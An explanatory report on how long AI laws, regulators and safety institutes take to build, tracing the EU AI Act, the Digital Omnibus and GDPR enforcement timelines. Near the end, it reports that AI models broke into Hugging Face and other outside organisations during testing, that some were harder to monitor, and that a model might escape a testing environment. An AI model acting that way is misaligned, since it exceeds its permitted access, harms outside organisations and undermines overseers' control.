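# How long AI laws, regulators and safety institutes take to build

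## The lead-time argument and how to date a new institution

AI governance consists of the laws, technical standards, regulators and testing bodies through which governments try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. These take time to build. A ministry drafts a proposal, a legislature amends and passes it, an agency hires staff, and officials write detailed guidance before an inspector can usefully ask a company for its records. Lead time is the period between deciding to build such an institution or rule and having it work.

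Some researchers expect AI systems within a few years that could do serious harm, for instance by helping people build weapons or break into computer networks. If a regulator takes longer to build than these systems take to arrive, a government that waits for proof of danger will have nothing ready when the proof comes. Whether governments should worry about this depends partly on how long they take to pass laws and set up institutions, which is harder to measure than it sounds.

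### The argument

In plain steps:

1. Institutions capable of governing advanced AI take years to build.
2. Dangerous AI capabilities may appear sooner than that, and nobody knows exactly when.
3. A government that starts building only once the danger is proven will therefore be late.
4. So governments should start before the danger is proven.

Winter and Bullock, two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, make the most explicit recent version of the argument in *Radical Optionality* (2026). It rests on four assumptions. First, there is a real possibility that transformative AI, which they define as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, will arrive within ten years. Second, nobody can say with confidence what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. Third, a technology with such large consequences for national security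 will inevitably need some government oversight. Fourth, building the capacity for that oversight will take years, so society cannot wait until the technology exists.

This is an insurance argument, which compares a modest, certain cost now with a large, uncertain loss later. It requires only a real chance of transformative AI. It doesn't require pessimism about the technology either, and a preview version of Winter and Bullock's essay adds the premise that the benefits will likely outweigh the risks. They mostly want governments to build the capacity to gather information and respond to it, through measures such as reporting requirements for AI developers, whistleblower protections, staff who can test models before release, and legal definitions that officials can update without a new statute. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation in the meantime, and they expect taxpayers to cover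 the cost, with negligible burdens on AI companies.

Others make versions of this argument. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, relayed it in issue 456 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contrasts AI capabilities, which improve significantly from month to month, with major legislation, which typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) draws the same contrast with international negotiations.

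The contrast between months and years is weaker than it looks, though. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) calculates the time from proposal to enactment for American federal measures that touch on AI, and compares it with the fewer than 100 days between the launches of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. One of its examples took 664 days, but that example is a research fellowship programme at the National Weather Service, and a new version number is a poor measure of danger. The argument needs to compare the time it takes to build a specific institution with the time until a specific harmful capability appears. The first can be taken from the historical record, but the second has to be forecast.

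### Why sceptics resist it

Anyone who thinks AI is overhyped will reject the argument's ten-year premise. Winter and Bullock call justifying that premise beyond the scope of their paper and address readers who already think transformative AI is possible. Someone who sees current systems as useful software with good marketing has no reason to accept the rest of the argument. Long lead times will not persuade such a reader either, because they see no urgency in building institutions they consider unnecessary.

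Sceptics also have a case about the risks of acting early. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI governance, quotes one expert as saying that the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, took several years to draft and that many people still saw it as rushed and premature. Another respondent called the claim that regulation must lag behind innovation "an old argument and not universally true". The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* argues for much deeper technical expertise in government, but warns that the EU's early steps may lock its institutions into a path that does not fit how AI develops. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example of this problem. Some current rules decide which models need risk management by how much computation was used to train them. Developers can now make a model more capable by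 using more computation when it runs, so a training threshold may miss models it was meant to catch.

Winter and Bullock's answer to this is to build capacity now and leave most of the rules for later, but the history of new public bodies suggests that the two are hard to separate. The Institute for Government's *Why new public bodies fail* summarises research on six British bodies, based on interviews with 35 people who helped to create them. Ministers abolished one of the bodies it cites, the Independent Commission on Civil Aviation Noise, within three years, because politicians, civil servants and its own leaders had never agreed what it was for. An AI regulator founded before anyone agrees on the danger could easily fail for the same reason. This objection is more troublesome than the one about hype, since it holds whatever one believes about AI.

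Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, suggests that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically feasible only when the consequences of inaction become too serious. If so, governments could ignore the advice to start early until a crisis, even if the advice is sound.

### Five milestones

A regulator passes through several stages between being proposed and having an effect, so there are several correct answers to how long it took to build. Five of these stages are worth dating separately.

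| Milestone | What happens | What it is evidence of | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A government publishes a formal plan for the law or body | Somebody with authority wants it | Votes, money, agreement on scope |
| Created | The law enters into force, or the body formally exists | Legal existence | Staff, and any duty on any company |
| Empowered | Legal powers or duties apply | The regulator could lawfully act | Guidance, expertise, willingness |
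| First act | The body runs its first test, information request or inspection | Working staff with access to something real | Any consequence for a company that refuses |
| First binding result | The body issues its first fine or order, or forces a change | Somebody outside government had to comply | Evidence that it can do this again, or against a larger company |

The gap between "created" and "empowered" often corresponds to a distinction European lawyers draw between a law's entry into force and its application. A law enters into force when it begins to exist legally, and it applies when its duties begin to bind, which is often later.

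A new body may exist only on paper at first. In spring 2019 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to set up a European Labour Authority. According to the European Institute of Public Administration's *More important than ever*, the authority was to do its full job of enforcing labour-mobility rules "from 2024 at the latest". Dating it from the agreement would therefore put its completion up to five years too early.

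The reverse case is a body with plenty of staff and no powers. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, spent the early 2020s preparing to enforce an online safety law that Parliament had not yet passed, so it could not yet compel companies to do anything under it. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, found in *Preparedness for online safety regulation* (2023) that Ofcom had 346 full-time equivalent staff on the work by March 2023, had spent about £56 million by the end of that financial year, and had completed 24 research projects by April.

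The date a regulator was "empowered" can mean the day its powers began or the day it could first enforce companies' duties. The auditors expected Ofcom's powers to begin two months after Royal Assent, the formal approval that turns a bill into law. But Ofcom would not be able to enforce the duties on companies until it had published the relevant codes of practice and guidance, and it had more than 40 regulatory documents to produce in all. When the two dates differ, giving a single date for "empowered" is misleading unless the writer says which one it is.

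A regulator may also hold powers for years without using them, and outsiders will struggle to tell why. If it has issued no fines, every company may be complying, or the regulator may have nobody able to catch the ones that aren't. A first act is slight evidence against the second explanation, since it shows that staff are looking. A first binding result is stronger evidence, but one fine against a cooperative local company does little to show that the regulator can enforce the law against foreign or uncooperative ones. The National Audit Office pointed out that most online services within Ofcom's remit had no corporate or economic presence in the UK, and that some might deliberately ignore the law.

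The milestones do not always come in order. During 2021–22 Ofcom worked with six service providers to understand how they moderated content, well before it had legal powers over online safety. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, usually cannot compel companies, so they can reach a first act without ever being empowered. A milestone can also be lost. The Institute for Government cites the Trade Remedies Authority, a British body that investigates unfair imports. New ministers had its power to bind the government cut back only two years after its launch.

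### What "operational" means

Officials use this word often and mean different things by it. The European Court of Auditors' *Future of EU agencies* (2020), which covers 37 agencies, dates each one by the year its founding act came into force. The auditors presumably chose that date because it is easy to look up and comparable across agencies, but it shows only when an agency was "created".

British practice puts the start of operations later. The Cabinet Office's *Setting Up a New Arm's-Length Body (ALB)* (2024) is a manual for departments founding public bodies that work at some distance from ministers. Before detailed project planning begins, the Treasury and Cabinet Office must have approved a business case, and officials must have dealt with any need for legislation. The department then recruits a chair first, so that the chair can help choose the board. Staff may need security vetting,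 and the department has to buy specialist computer systems. According to the manual, lead-in times for the right people and equipment can be long. The first formal review follows 18 to 24 months after the body starts operating, so even the government does not expect to judge a new body's work much before it is two years old.

The National Audit Office used an even stricter test for online safety, calling the regime "fully operational" only when all of it was in place, including complete codes and guidance. In mid-2023, Ofcom did not expect to reach that point before 2025. Under the European Court of Auditors' method, the same regime would count as existing from the day its founding act came into force.

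The most useful definition of "operational" is "able to do its main job", so the date an institution becomes operational depends on what that job is. A testing institute is operational when it can competently test an important model. A regulator meant to stop unsafe products is not operational until it can force a company to stop.

### Where to start the clock

The choice of starting date can matter as much as the choice of end date. Britain's online safety law received Royal Assent in October 2023, according to the page for the UK Parliament's *Preparedness for online safety regulation* inquiry. The National Audit Office's timeline includes at least five possible starting dates.

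| Starting point | Date | Months to Royal Assent |
|---|---|---|
| Government publishes a white paper (a policy statement) on online harms | April 2019 | 54 |
| Government says it is "minded to" appoint Ofcom | February 2020 | 44 |
| Government confirms Ofcom as the regulator | December 2020 | 34 |
| Government publishes a draft bill | May 2021 | 29 |
| The bill enters the House of Commons | March 2022 | 19 |

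One law took 19 months or 54, and neither figure is wrong.

Measuring from the first official paper includes the years of argument that precede a bill, but it makes governments that publish such papers look slower than those that do the same thinking in private. A formal proposal is the fairest starting point for comparing countries because it has a public date and some legal content. Measuring from the proposal still omits earlier decisions and delays. The European Court of Auditors found that politicians had decided to create three agencies, for fundamental rights, asylum support and labour, before the European Commission had proposed them or assessed the alternatives. In Britain, according to the Cabinet Office manual, departments usually submit about twice as many bids for legislation as a parliamentary session has room for, so measuring from when a bill appears leaves out the time spent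 waiting for a place.

The triggering event, meaning the scandal or accident that made ministers act, is the hardest of the three starting points to date. Historians can nearly always find an earlier warning, and they choose among the candidates with hindsight. But it fits the lead-time argument best, because that argument concerns how long a government would need once the danger had become obvious. Counting from the formal proposal leaves out the months in which ministers argue about whether to respond at all, so it understates the time needed by a government that plans to wait.

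*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* measures the time from proposal to enactment, which has two more limits. The measurement stops at "created", before anything has to work. It also gives no figure for bills that never pass, so any average drawn from it covers only bills that passed.

### Inherited capacity

Some institutions look quick to build because much of the work happened before the start date used to time them. Inherited capacity is the laws, staff and offices that already existed on that date and shortened the build.

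Ofcom already had much of the experience and funding it needed to prepare for online safety regulation. It had regulated on-demand programmes since 2016 and video-sharing platforms since 2020, and it designed its supervision of the largest online services partly on lessons from the video work. It could pay for its preparations with radio-spectrum licence fees that it would otherwise have passed to the Treasury. A country with no such regulator could copy the British statute word for word and still take years longer to enforce it. The European Court of Auditors notes that the EU police agency Europol and the three EU financial supervisors also took over from earlier multinational bodies. By contrast, according to the Institute for Government, the first leaders of Britain's Trade Remedies Authority had to build functions that the country had not performed for decades.

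Both sides of the lead-time dispute can cite these cases. A sceptic can say that governments already have competent regulators and can assign them to AI when the need becomes clear. A supporter of early building can reply that those regulators were quick only because somebody had started years before. The kind of capacity a body inherits would help to decide between them. Nearly every government already has payroll departments, lawyers and enforcement procedures, but people who can test an advanced AI model are a more specialised resource, and a new duty may need many specialists whom the old organisation never employed. Despite its advantages, Ofcom estimated in 2020 that online safety would need almost 350 extra staff, an increase of more than 35 per cent in its total staff, and by early 2023 it had raised the estimate to more than 450.

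The Ofcom case also suggests a drawback of starting early. Ministers kept changing the bill while Ofcom prepared for it, so Ofcom had to adjust its plans. In March 2022 they added fraudulent advertising, and in November they removed the measures on content that was legal but harmful to adults. But Ofcom also used the delays to get ahead with its drafting. By June 2023 it planned to open its first consultation very shortly after its powers began, having earlier allowed itself 100 days. Early preparation shortened the later stages but did little to speed up the parliamentary one.

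### One invented regulator, four durations

In this invented example, a government publishes a bill to set up a Model Safety Inspectorate, which would check advanced AI models before companies release them.

| Month | Event | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The government publishes the bill | Proposed |
| 6 | The law enters into force; the inspectorate has a director and a borrowed office | Created |
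| 20 | Companies must now report their safety tests | Empowered |
| 38 | Inspectors send their first compulsory request for information | First act |
| 60 | The inspectorate orders a company to withdraw a model, and the company complies | First binding result |

People can accurately give different lead times for the same inspectorate, depending on which milestone they count to. A minister could tell voters that it took 6 months, while a company's lawyer could say 20 months because that is when the duties began. The head of testing could say 38 months, because it took another year and a half to recruit people who understood the models. A campaigner could say 60 months, counting until unsafe models came off the market.

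If the government had published a discussion paper a year before the bill, counting from that paper would change the four figures to 18, 32, 50 and 72 months. The figures could also depend on what the regulator inherited. If half the inspectors had come from a telecoms regulator that had spent four years assembling a software-testing laboratory, a country without such a laboratory could not plan on reaching its first inspection in 38 months, however closely it followed the same law.

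Suppose a model with a dangerous capability appears in month 30, when the law has existed for 24 months and the reporting duties for 10. If the inspectorate's job is to make companies disclose what they have found, it was ready in time. If its job is to examine the model itself, it is 8 months late. If its job is to get the model withdrawn, it is 30 months late. For the inspectorate to be ready to do that in time on the same timetable, the government would have had to publish its bill two and a half years earlier, five years before the capability appeared.

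## The EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement

Nearly every milestone in the EU's AI Act has an official date, and different parts of the Act reached those milestones at very different times. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, on 2 August 2026, a little over 63 months later. Some of the Act's heaviest duties will not apply until 2028.

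*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes four levels of risk for AI systems. Companies may not sell systems in the top level. High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control medical devices, must meet a long list of requirements. Chatbots and some other systems must tell people that they are dealing with AI, and the rest face almost no new duties. General-purpose models have their own rules, with extra ones for models that pose "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm.

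Only the Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while authorities in the 27 member states enforce most of the other rules. The EU therefore had to build one central office and 27 national enforcement systems at the same time, and the two efforts went very differently.

### Making the law

The Commission first set out its ideas in a white paper in February 2020. That October, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, national leaders invited the Commission to provide a clear, objective definition of high-risk AI. The Commission formally proposed the Act in April 2021, 14 months after the white paper. Parliament and the Council then each had to settle a position before negotiating a common text.

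| Date | Event | Full months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council agrees its position | 19 |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position | 25 |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political agreement | 31 |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| 2 February 2025 | The bans on the most harmful uses apply | 45 |
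| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 51 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
| 24 August 2026 | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information | 64 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for most high-risk systems apply | 79 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply | 87 |

Counting from the white paper adds 14 months to each figure, which makes the wait for enforcement powers about 77 months.

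Lawmaking took about 39 of the 63 months, and the remaining 24 were a transition period that legislators chose. Only the 39 months are evidence of how slowly the EU legislates. In an emergency, Parliament and the Council could have written a shorter transition into the text, so a sceptic of the lead-time argument can fairly discount some of the 63 months. But governments and the Commission were supposed to use the transition to hire people, appoint advisers and write guidance, and much of that work was still late.

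Parliament and the Council negotiated for about six months and reached a deal after three days of near-continuous talks. They had spent most of the time before that settling their own positions separately. The Council gave its final approval on 21 May 2024, five months after the deal.

As with Britain's online safety law, "empowered" could mean either the date the rules applied or the date regulators could enforce them. The bans applied from February 2025, but the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* says enforcement starts in August 2026, 18 months later. For general-purpose models the gap was a year, during which the Commission could not punish companies that broke the law by ignoring their duties. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, saw the supervision during that year first-hand and calls it very cooperative in *Takeaways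 for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### General-purpose models, a late addition

The 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models. It regulated AI systems according to their intended use, and a model that could write poems, computer code or legal letters had no single intended use.

Council drafts began to mention general-purpose AI in late 2021. The Council's formal position, adopted in December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, included a short part on it that left the Commission to work out later how the high-risk requirements should apply. Parliament went further in June 2023, with specific duties for what it called foundation models. That autumn France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for such models and preferred codes of conduct. Under the compromise agreed in December 2023, every provider of a general-purpose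 model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

There are two reasonable places to start the clock for this part of the law:

| Starting point | Months to entry into force | Months to duties | Months to enforcement powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council position, December 2022 | 20 | 32 | 44 |
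| Parliament position, June 2023 | 14 | 26 | 38 |

Both figures are well under the 63 months for the Act as a whole, and they are more relevant to dangerous capabilities because these rules cover the most advanced models. A sceptic can point out that the EU noticed a new kind of AI halfway through a negotiation and had enforceable rules for it in under four years.

That speed depended on the negotiation already being under way. The Commission had spent years on the definitions, the division of labour with national governments and the system of fines, and officials could add the new rules to that work. This was an unusual form of inherited capacity, because it came from an unfinished bill. A government starting a new law in December 2022 would have had to do the earlier work as well.

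The figures also leave out older models. Providers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. That deadline is 75 months after the original proposal.

### The Digital Omnibus

By 2025 the EU was heading for a deadline it could not sensibly keep. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the technical standards that would tell companies how to meet them were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, and the other institutions dealt with it quickly:

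- The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026.
- Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May.
- Parliament adopted the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June.
- The Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, carried it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

The amendment postponing duties under the Act took about eight months to go from proposal to entry into force, compared with 39 months for the Act itself. It took effect six days before those duties would have started to apply.

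The Omnibus delayed the duties for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement, by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It delayed the duties for high-risk AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, by 12 months, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. If the new dates hold, the longest wait from proposal to application will be more than seven years.

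The Omnibus postponement supports the lead-time argument more for some dangers than for others. The Omnibus did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, so the postponement is weak evidence of how soon the EU could respond to a model that helps people build weapons. For someone worried about unfair hiring software or faulty medical AI, the delay is the most important fact about the Act.

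The eight months don't show that the EU can build institutions quickly either. Legislators were changing a limited number of provisions, most of the affected companies wanted more time, everyone faced the same August deadline, and a postponement needs no staff to put it into effect. The Future of Privacy Forum calls the process swift and adds that the amendments left the Act's core obligations untouched.

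The amendments also gave the AI Office sole authority over AI systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, made the underlying general-purpose model. They made it the supervisor of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines as well. Governments got more time to open regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under official supervision. The new deadline is August 2027 on the Commission's timeline but December 2027 on the Council's.

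The Omnibus also quickly added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* links the ban to outrage earlier in 2026 over nude images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company. By late February some governments were discussing new prohibitions. Finland opposed adding any because they could delay adoption of the Omnibus until closer to August, according to comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026). But negotiators included the ban in the May deal, and it applied from 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

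Even counting from New Year's Day, the EU took only 11 months to go from scandal to binding ban, the fastest rule-making in the Act's history. People who doubt that AI laws and institutions need to be built early can cite this example, but legislators were adding to an existing list of bans, through an amending law already in progress.

Enforcing the new ban may take longer. The Brussels Times (2026) reported that on the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps on their services, but under the Digital Services Act, an older law on online platforms. The guidelines explaining the ban were still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027. The AI Office and national authorities are responsible for enforcing the ban, and several countries had not chosen their authorities.

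### Late authorities, advisers and guidance

Each government had to name, by 2 August 2025, at least a market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems already on sale, and a notifying authority, which approves the independent bodies that assess high-risk systems before they go on sale.

Many governments missed that deadline, according to the tracking site artificialintelligenceact.eu. Six weeks later, Ireland announced that it had designated some 15 authorities, which it said made it one of the few countries fully ready (Euronews, 2025).

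Later counts differ because they measure different things. The Commission keeps a public list of single points of contact, the one office in each country that outsiders can approach. In March 2026, according to Marcelin, it had entries for eight of the 27 countries. An April copy of the list, on the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page, marks three of the eight as awaiting a final national decision. The site artificialintelligenceact.eu counted designations instead. On 17 June, it listed nine countries that had named both kinds of authority, 12 that had partly done so and six that had named none.

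The November count is second-hand, reported by Politico and relayed by the Russian news site 72news.ru in *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Sixteen governments were late. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had chosen no authority, and ten others had made only preliminary decisions. If that is right, about 11 countries had finished by some 15 months after the deadline, perhaps two more than in June.

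EU governments have done much better at listing the bodies that protect fundamental rights than at choosing AI regulators. The lists were due by November 2024, and artificialintelligenceact.eu reports that all 27 governments have now made theirs. Those bodies already existed, so governments only had to name them, whereas choosing an AI regulator means deciding which ministry gets the job, paying for it and often passing a national law.

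Estonia shows how one delay can contribute to another. In November 2026 the Commission criticised the country for its slowness in setting up AI supervision. ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework* reports that Liisa Pakosta, the justice and digital affairs minister, blamed the delay partly on the EU's decision to amend its AI legislation. She expected the necessary decisions early in the next parliament's term and said she would prefer a single EU authority. The Omnibus left the August 2025 deadline unchanged, and many governments had missed it before the Commission proposed any amendments, though a government can reasonably hesitate to set up an office for rules that Brussels is rewriting.

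The Commission can bring an infringement procedure against a government that fails to name an authority, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, has asked it to do so. The bans and transparency rules apply even in countries without an authority, but those countries have nobody to enforce them against the many systems outside the AI Office's remit.

The EU's advisory bodies were also late. The Act provides for a Scientific Panel of independent experts, who advise on advanced models, and an Advisory Forum of companies, academics and campaign groups. Both were due by 2 August 2025, but applications for the Forum did not close until September. Seven months later the Commission had still not announced the members, and more than 30 organisations and researchers complained in a letter to the head of the AI Office (Statewatch, *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*,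 2026).

The Commission appointed both bodies around the start of June 2026, ten months late, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). The Panel, with 60 experts, still held its first meeting before enforcement began, just in time for its main job. The Forum was supposed to give outsiders a voice in how the EU put the Act into practice, but by the time it had any members, Parliament and the Council had already agreed on the largest set of changes to the Act so far. As the letter's signatories pointed out, an existing Forum could have advised on those changes.

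Written guidance followed a similar pattern. The Future of Privacy Forum gives most of the dates in this table:

| Guidance | When companies needed it | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025, when the bans applied | 4 February 2025 |
| Code of Practice for general-purpose models | 2 May 2025, the legal deadline | 10 July 2025 |
| Reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems | August 2025, the legal deadline | Draft in September 2025; no final version by late July 2026 |
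| Which systems count as high-risk | February 2026, the original legal deadline | Draft in May 2026; the Omnibus allows until August 2027 for the final version |
| Labelling AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, when most of the duties applied | 20 July 2026 |

These delays are short compared with 63 months, but they left companies little or no time to use the guidance before their duties began. The explanation of the bans came two days after the bans took effect. The voluntary Code of Practice, which gives developers of general-purpose models a way to show that they comply, came about three weeks before their duties started, instead of the three months they should have had.

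The situation has since improved somewhat. In November 2026 the Commission published a draft template for assessing how certain high-risk systems affect people's rights, more than a year before anyone must use it. The lead time is that long only because of the postponement.

### The first requests for information

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained its powers over providers of general-purpose models. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to correct a problem or reduce a risk. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

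The AI Office may begin with an informal dialogue and then send a request for information. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can send a second request to a company that ignores the first, and the company risks a fine if it ignores both. The Commission can then evaluate the model or order specific measures, and the largest fines come last.

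The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Euractiv had already reported the requests on the 26th, so the earlier date is almost certainly right. That puts the Act's first formal request 22 days after the powers began.

The Commission sent two sets of questions. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that not every provider had received a request, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. The other set, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their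 training data or had not answered the Commission's informal questions about copyright.

The AI Office took only 22 days to act once it had enforcement powers, but it had existed since 2024 and had spent the previous year talking to the same companies under rules it could not yet enforce. By August it knew which of them had failed to answer. Its speed is good evidence for building a regulator before it needs to act, but does little to show that a new office could act as quickly.

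The powers also arrived just after the incidents in which they would have been most useful. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during a security test, its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, also during testing. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) mentions both incidents as background to the August requests, though a Commission spokesman said the questions were mostly about safety and copyright.

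The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic its specific questions on 6 November, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. By then all the companies had answered the August requests, and the Office was still analysing their replies. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

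Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists why the Commission had to ask. Companies must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and she said they had done so. But the reports did not give a complete picture, and the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If so, earlier enforcement would not have made reporting complete, because a company cannot report incidents it hasn't noticed.

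After the incidents, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment. The Act's rules concern models on the EU market, but a company may be testing one it has not yet released. Negotiators settled this part of the text in 2023, when few people expected the law's first serious test to involve an incident inside a laboratory.

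The AI Office appears not to have issued a fine or a corrective order under the Act by early December 2026. In October Euronews described the Commission as investigating the two companies, but in November Virkkunen said that the first steps are always requests for information and that investigations were possible. Later that month three campaign groups, with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, the removal of models from the market. According to Uuk's summary of their letter, they also complained that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU still needs the capacity to check those declarations.

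The first action under the AI Act came 64 months after the law was proposed. By early December, at 67 months, the Act had not yet produced a binding result.

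## The GDPR: how long enforcement of an earlier EU law took

By December 2026 the Commission had held its AI Act enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to show how long the EU takes to turn a new power into a fine that a company pays or an order that it obeys. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has a longer record. It limits what organisations may do with information about people, and regulators can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its turnover for breaking it. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology laws, the Commission proposed the GDPR on 25 January 2012 and the law's duties applied from 25 May 2018, 76 months later.

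| Date | Event | Full months since the proposal | Full months since the duties applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2012 | The Commission proposes the GDPR | 0 | |
| 12 March 2014 | Parliament adopts its position | 25 | |
| 15 June 2015 | The Council adopts its position | 40 | |
| 15 December 2015 | Negotiators reach a deal | 46 | |
| 24 May 2016 | The GDPR enters into force | 51 | |
| 25 May 2018 | Its duties apply | 76 | 0 |
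| 21 January 2019 | France fines Google €50 million | 83 | 7 |
| 9 December 2020 | Ireland fines Twitter €450,000 | 106 | 30 |
| 31 December 2022 | Ireland fines Meta €390 million over Facebook and Instagram | 131 | 55 |
| 12 May 2023 | Ireland fines Meta €1.2 billion | 135 | 59 |

The GDPR took a year longer than the AI Act to enter into force. The national governments in the Council accounted for much of the difference. They took 40 months to agree on their position on the GDPR, according to IAPP's *Key dates for EU initiatives*, compared with 19 months for the AI Act.

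Legislators also had fewer new rules to write. Daniel Solove, an American professor of privacy law, notes that most of the GDPR's rules are the same as, or similar to, those in the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive. National regulators had been enforcing versions of those rules for years. In a field with no existing rules or regulators, a similar law would probably take longer than the GDPR did.

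### The same complaint in France and Ireland

On the day the GDPR's duties began to apply, the Austrian campaign group noyb filed complaints against Google, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, accusing them of forcing users to consent to the use of their data. Three days later, the French group La Quadrature du Net filed a complaint against Google on behalf of 10,000 people. Less than eight months after that, France's regulator, the CNIL, fined Google 50 million euros (European Data Protection Board, *The CNIL’s restricted committee imposes a financial penalty of 50 Million euros*, 2019). According to noyb (2019), it was the largest privacy fine up to then.

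The complaints about Meta's Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp ended up with Ireland's Data Protection Commission. It decided the Facebook and Instagram complaints on 31 December 2022 and the WhatsApp complaint on 12 January 2023. They took 55 months, about seven times as long as the French case.

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that operates across the EU answers mainly to one lead authority, the regulator in the country of its main European establishment. For many American technology companies that country is Ireland. But the CNIL decided that Google's Irish subsidiary lacked decision-making power over the data, as the law blog Inside Privacy explains. Google therefore had no main establishment in the EU, so the one-stop shop did not apply and the CNIL could act alone. Google was due to move its European operations to Ireland the day after the fine, so a complaint filed a year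 later would probably have gone to the Irish regulator.

This is fairly good evidence that the lead-authority system causes delay, although the Irish cases involved a harder legal question about what entitles a social network to use personal data for targeted advertising. Europe's regulators disagreed about the answer.

### How a cross-border case slows down

The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other national authorities whose residents the case affects, which can object. If the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, which includes the heads of the national authorities, makes a ruling that binds the lead authority. The lead authority issues its final decision only after these steps, and the company can then challenge it in court.

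Ireland's first decision in a cross-border case against a big technology company went through all of these steps except the last. Twitter reported a data breach on 8 January 2019. Irish officials sent their draft decision to the other authorities on 22 May 2020, the Board ruled on 9 November and Ireland issued its final decision on 9 December, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry Concerning Twitter International Company (‘TIC’)*. Austria, Germany and Italy had complained that Ireland's proposed fine, between €135,000 and €275,000, was too small to deter anyone, and the Board told Ireland to raise it, according to the National Law Review. Ireland fined Twitter €450,000, which the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *Today’s Twitter decision exposes a dismal view* (2020) still called meagre.

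The case took 23 months. Ireland took 16 of them to send out a draft, and the dispute with other countries took about six and a half. Formal disputes are also rare. The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) counts around 1,500 draft decisions by lead authorities up to November 2023 and only nine binding rulings by the Board in disputes over them. In all nine, the Board told the lead authority to change its draft, and several of the rulings led to large fines. A regulator that expects other countries to contest a draft also has a reason to spend longer on it, and that extra time would not be counted as time lost to disputes.

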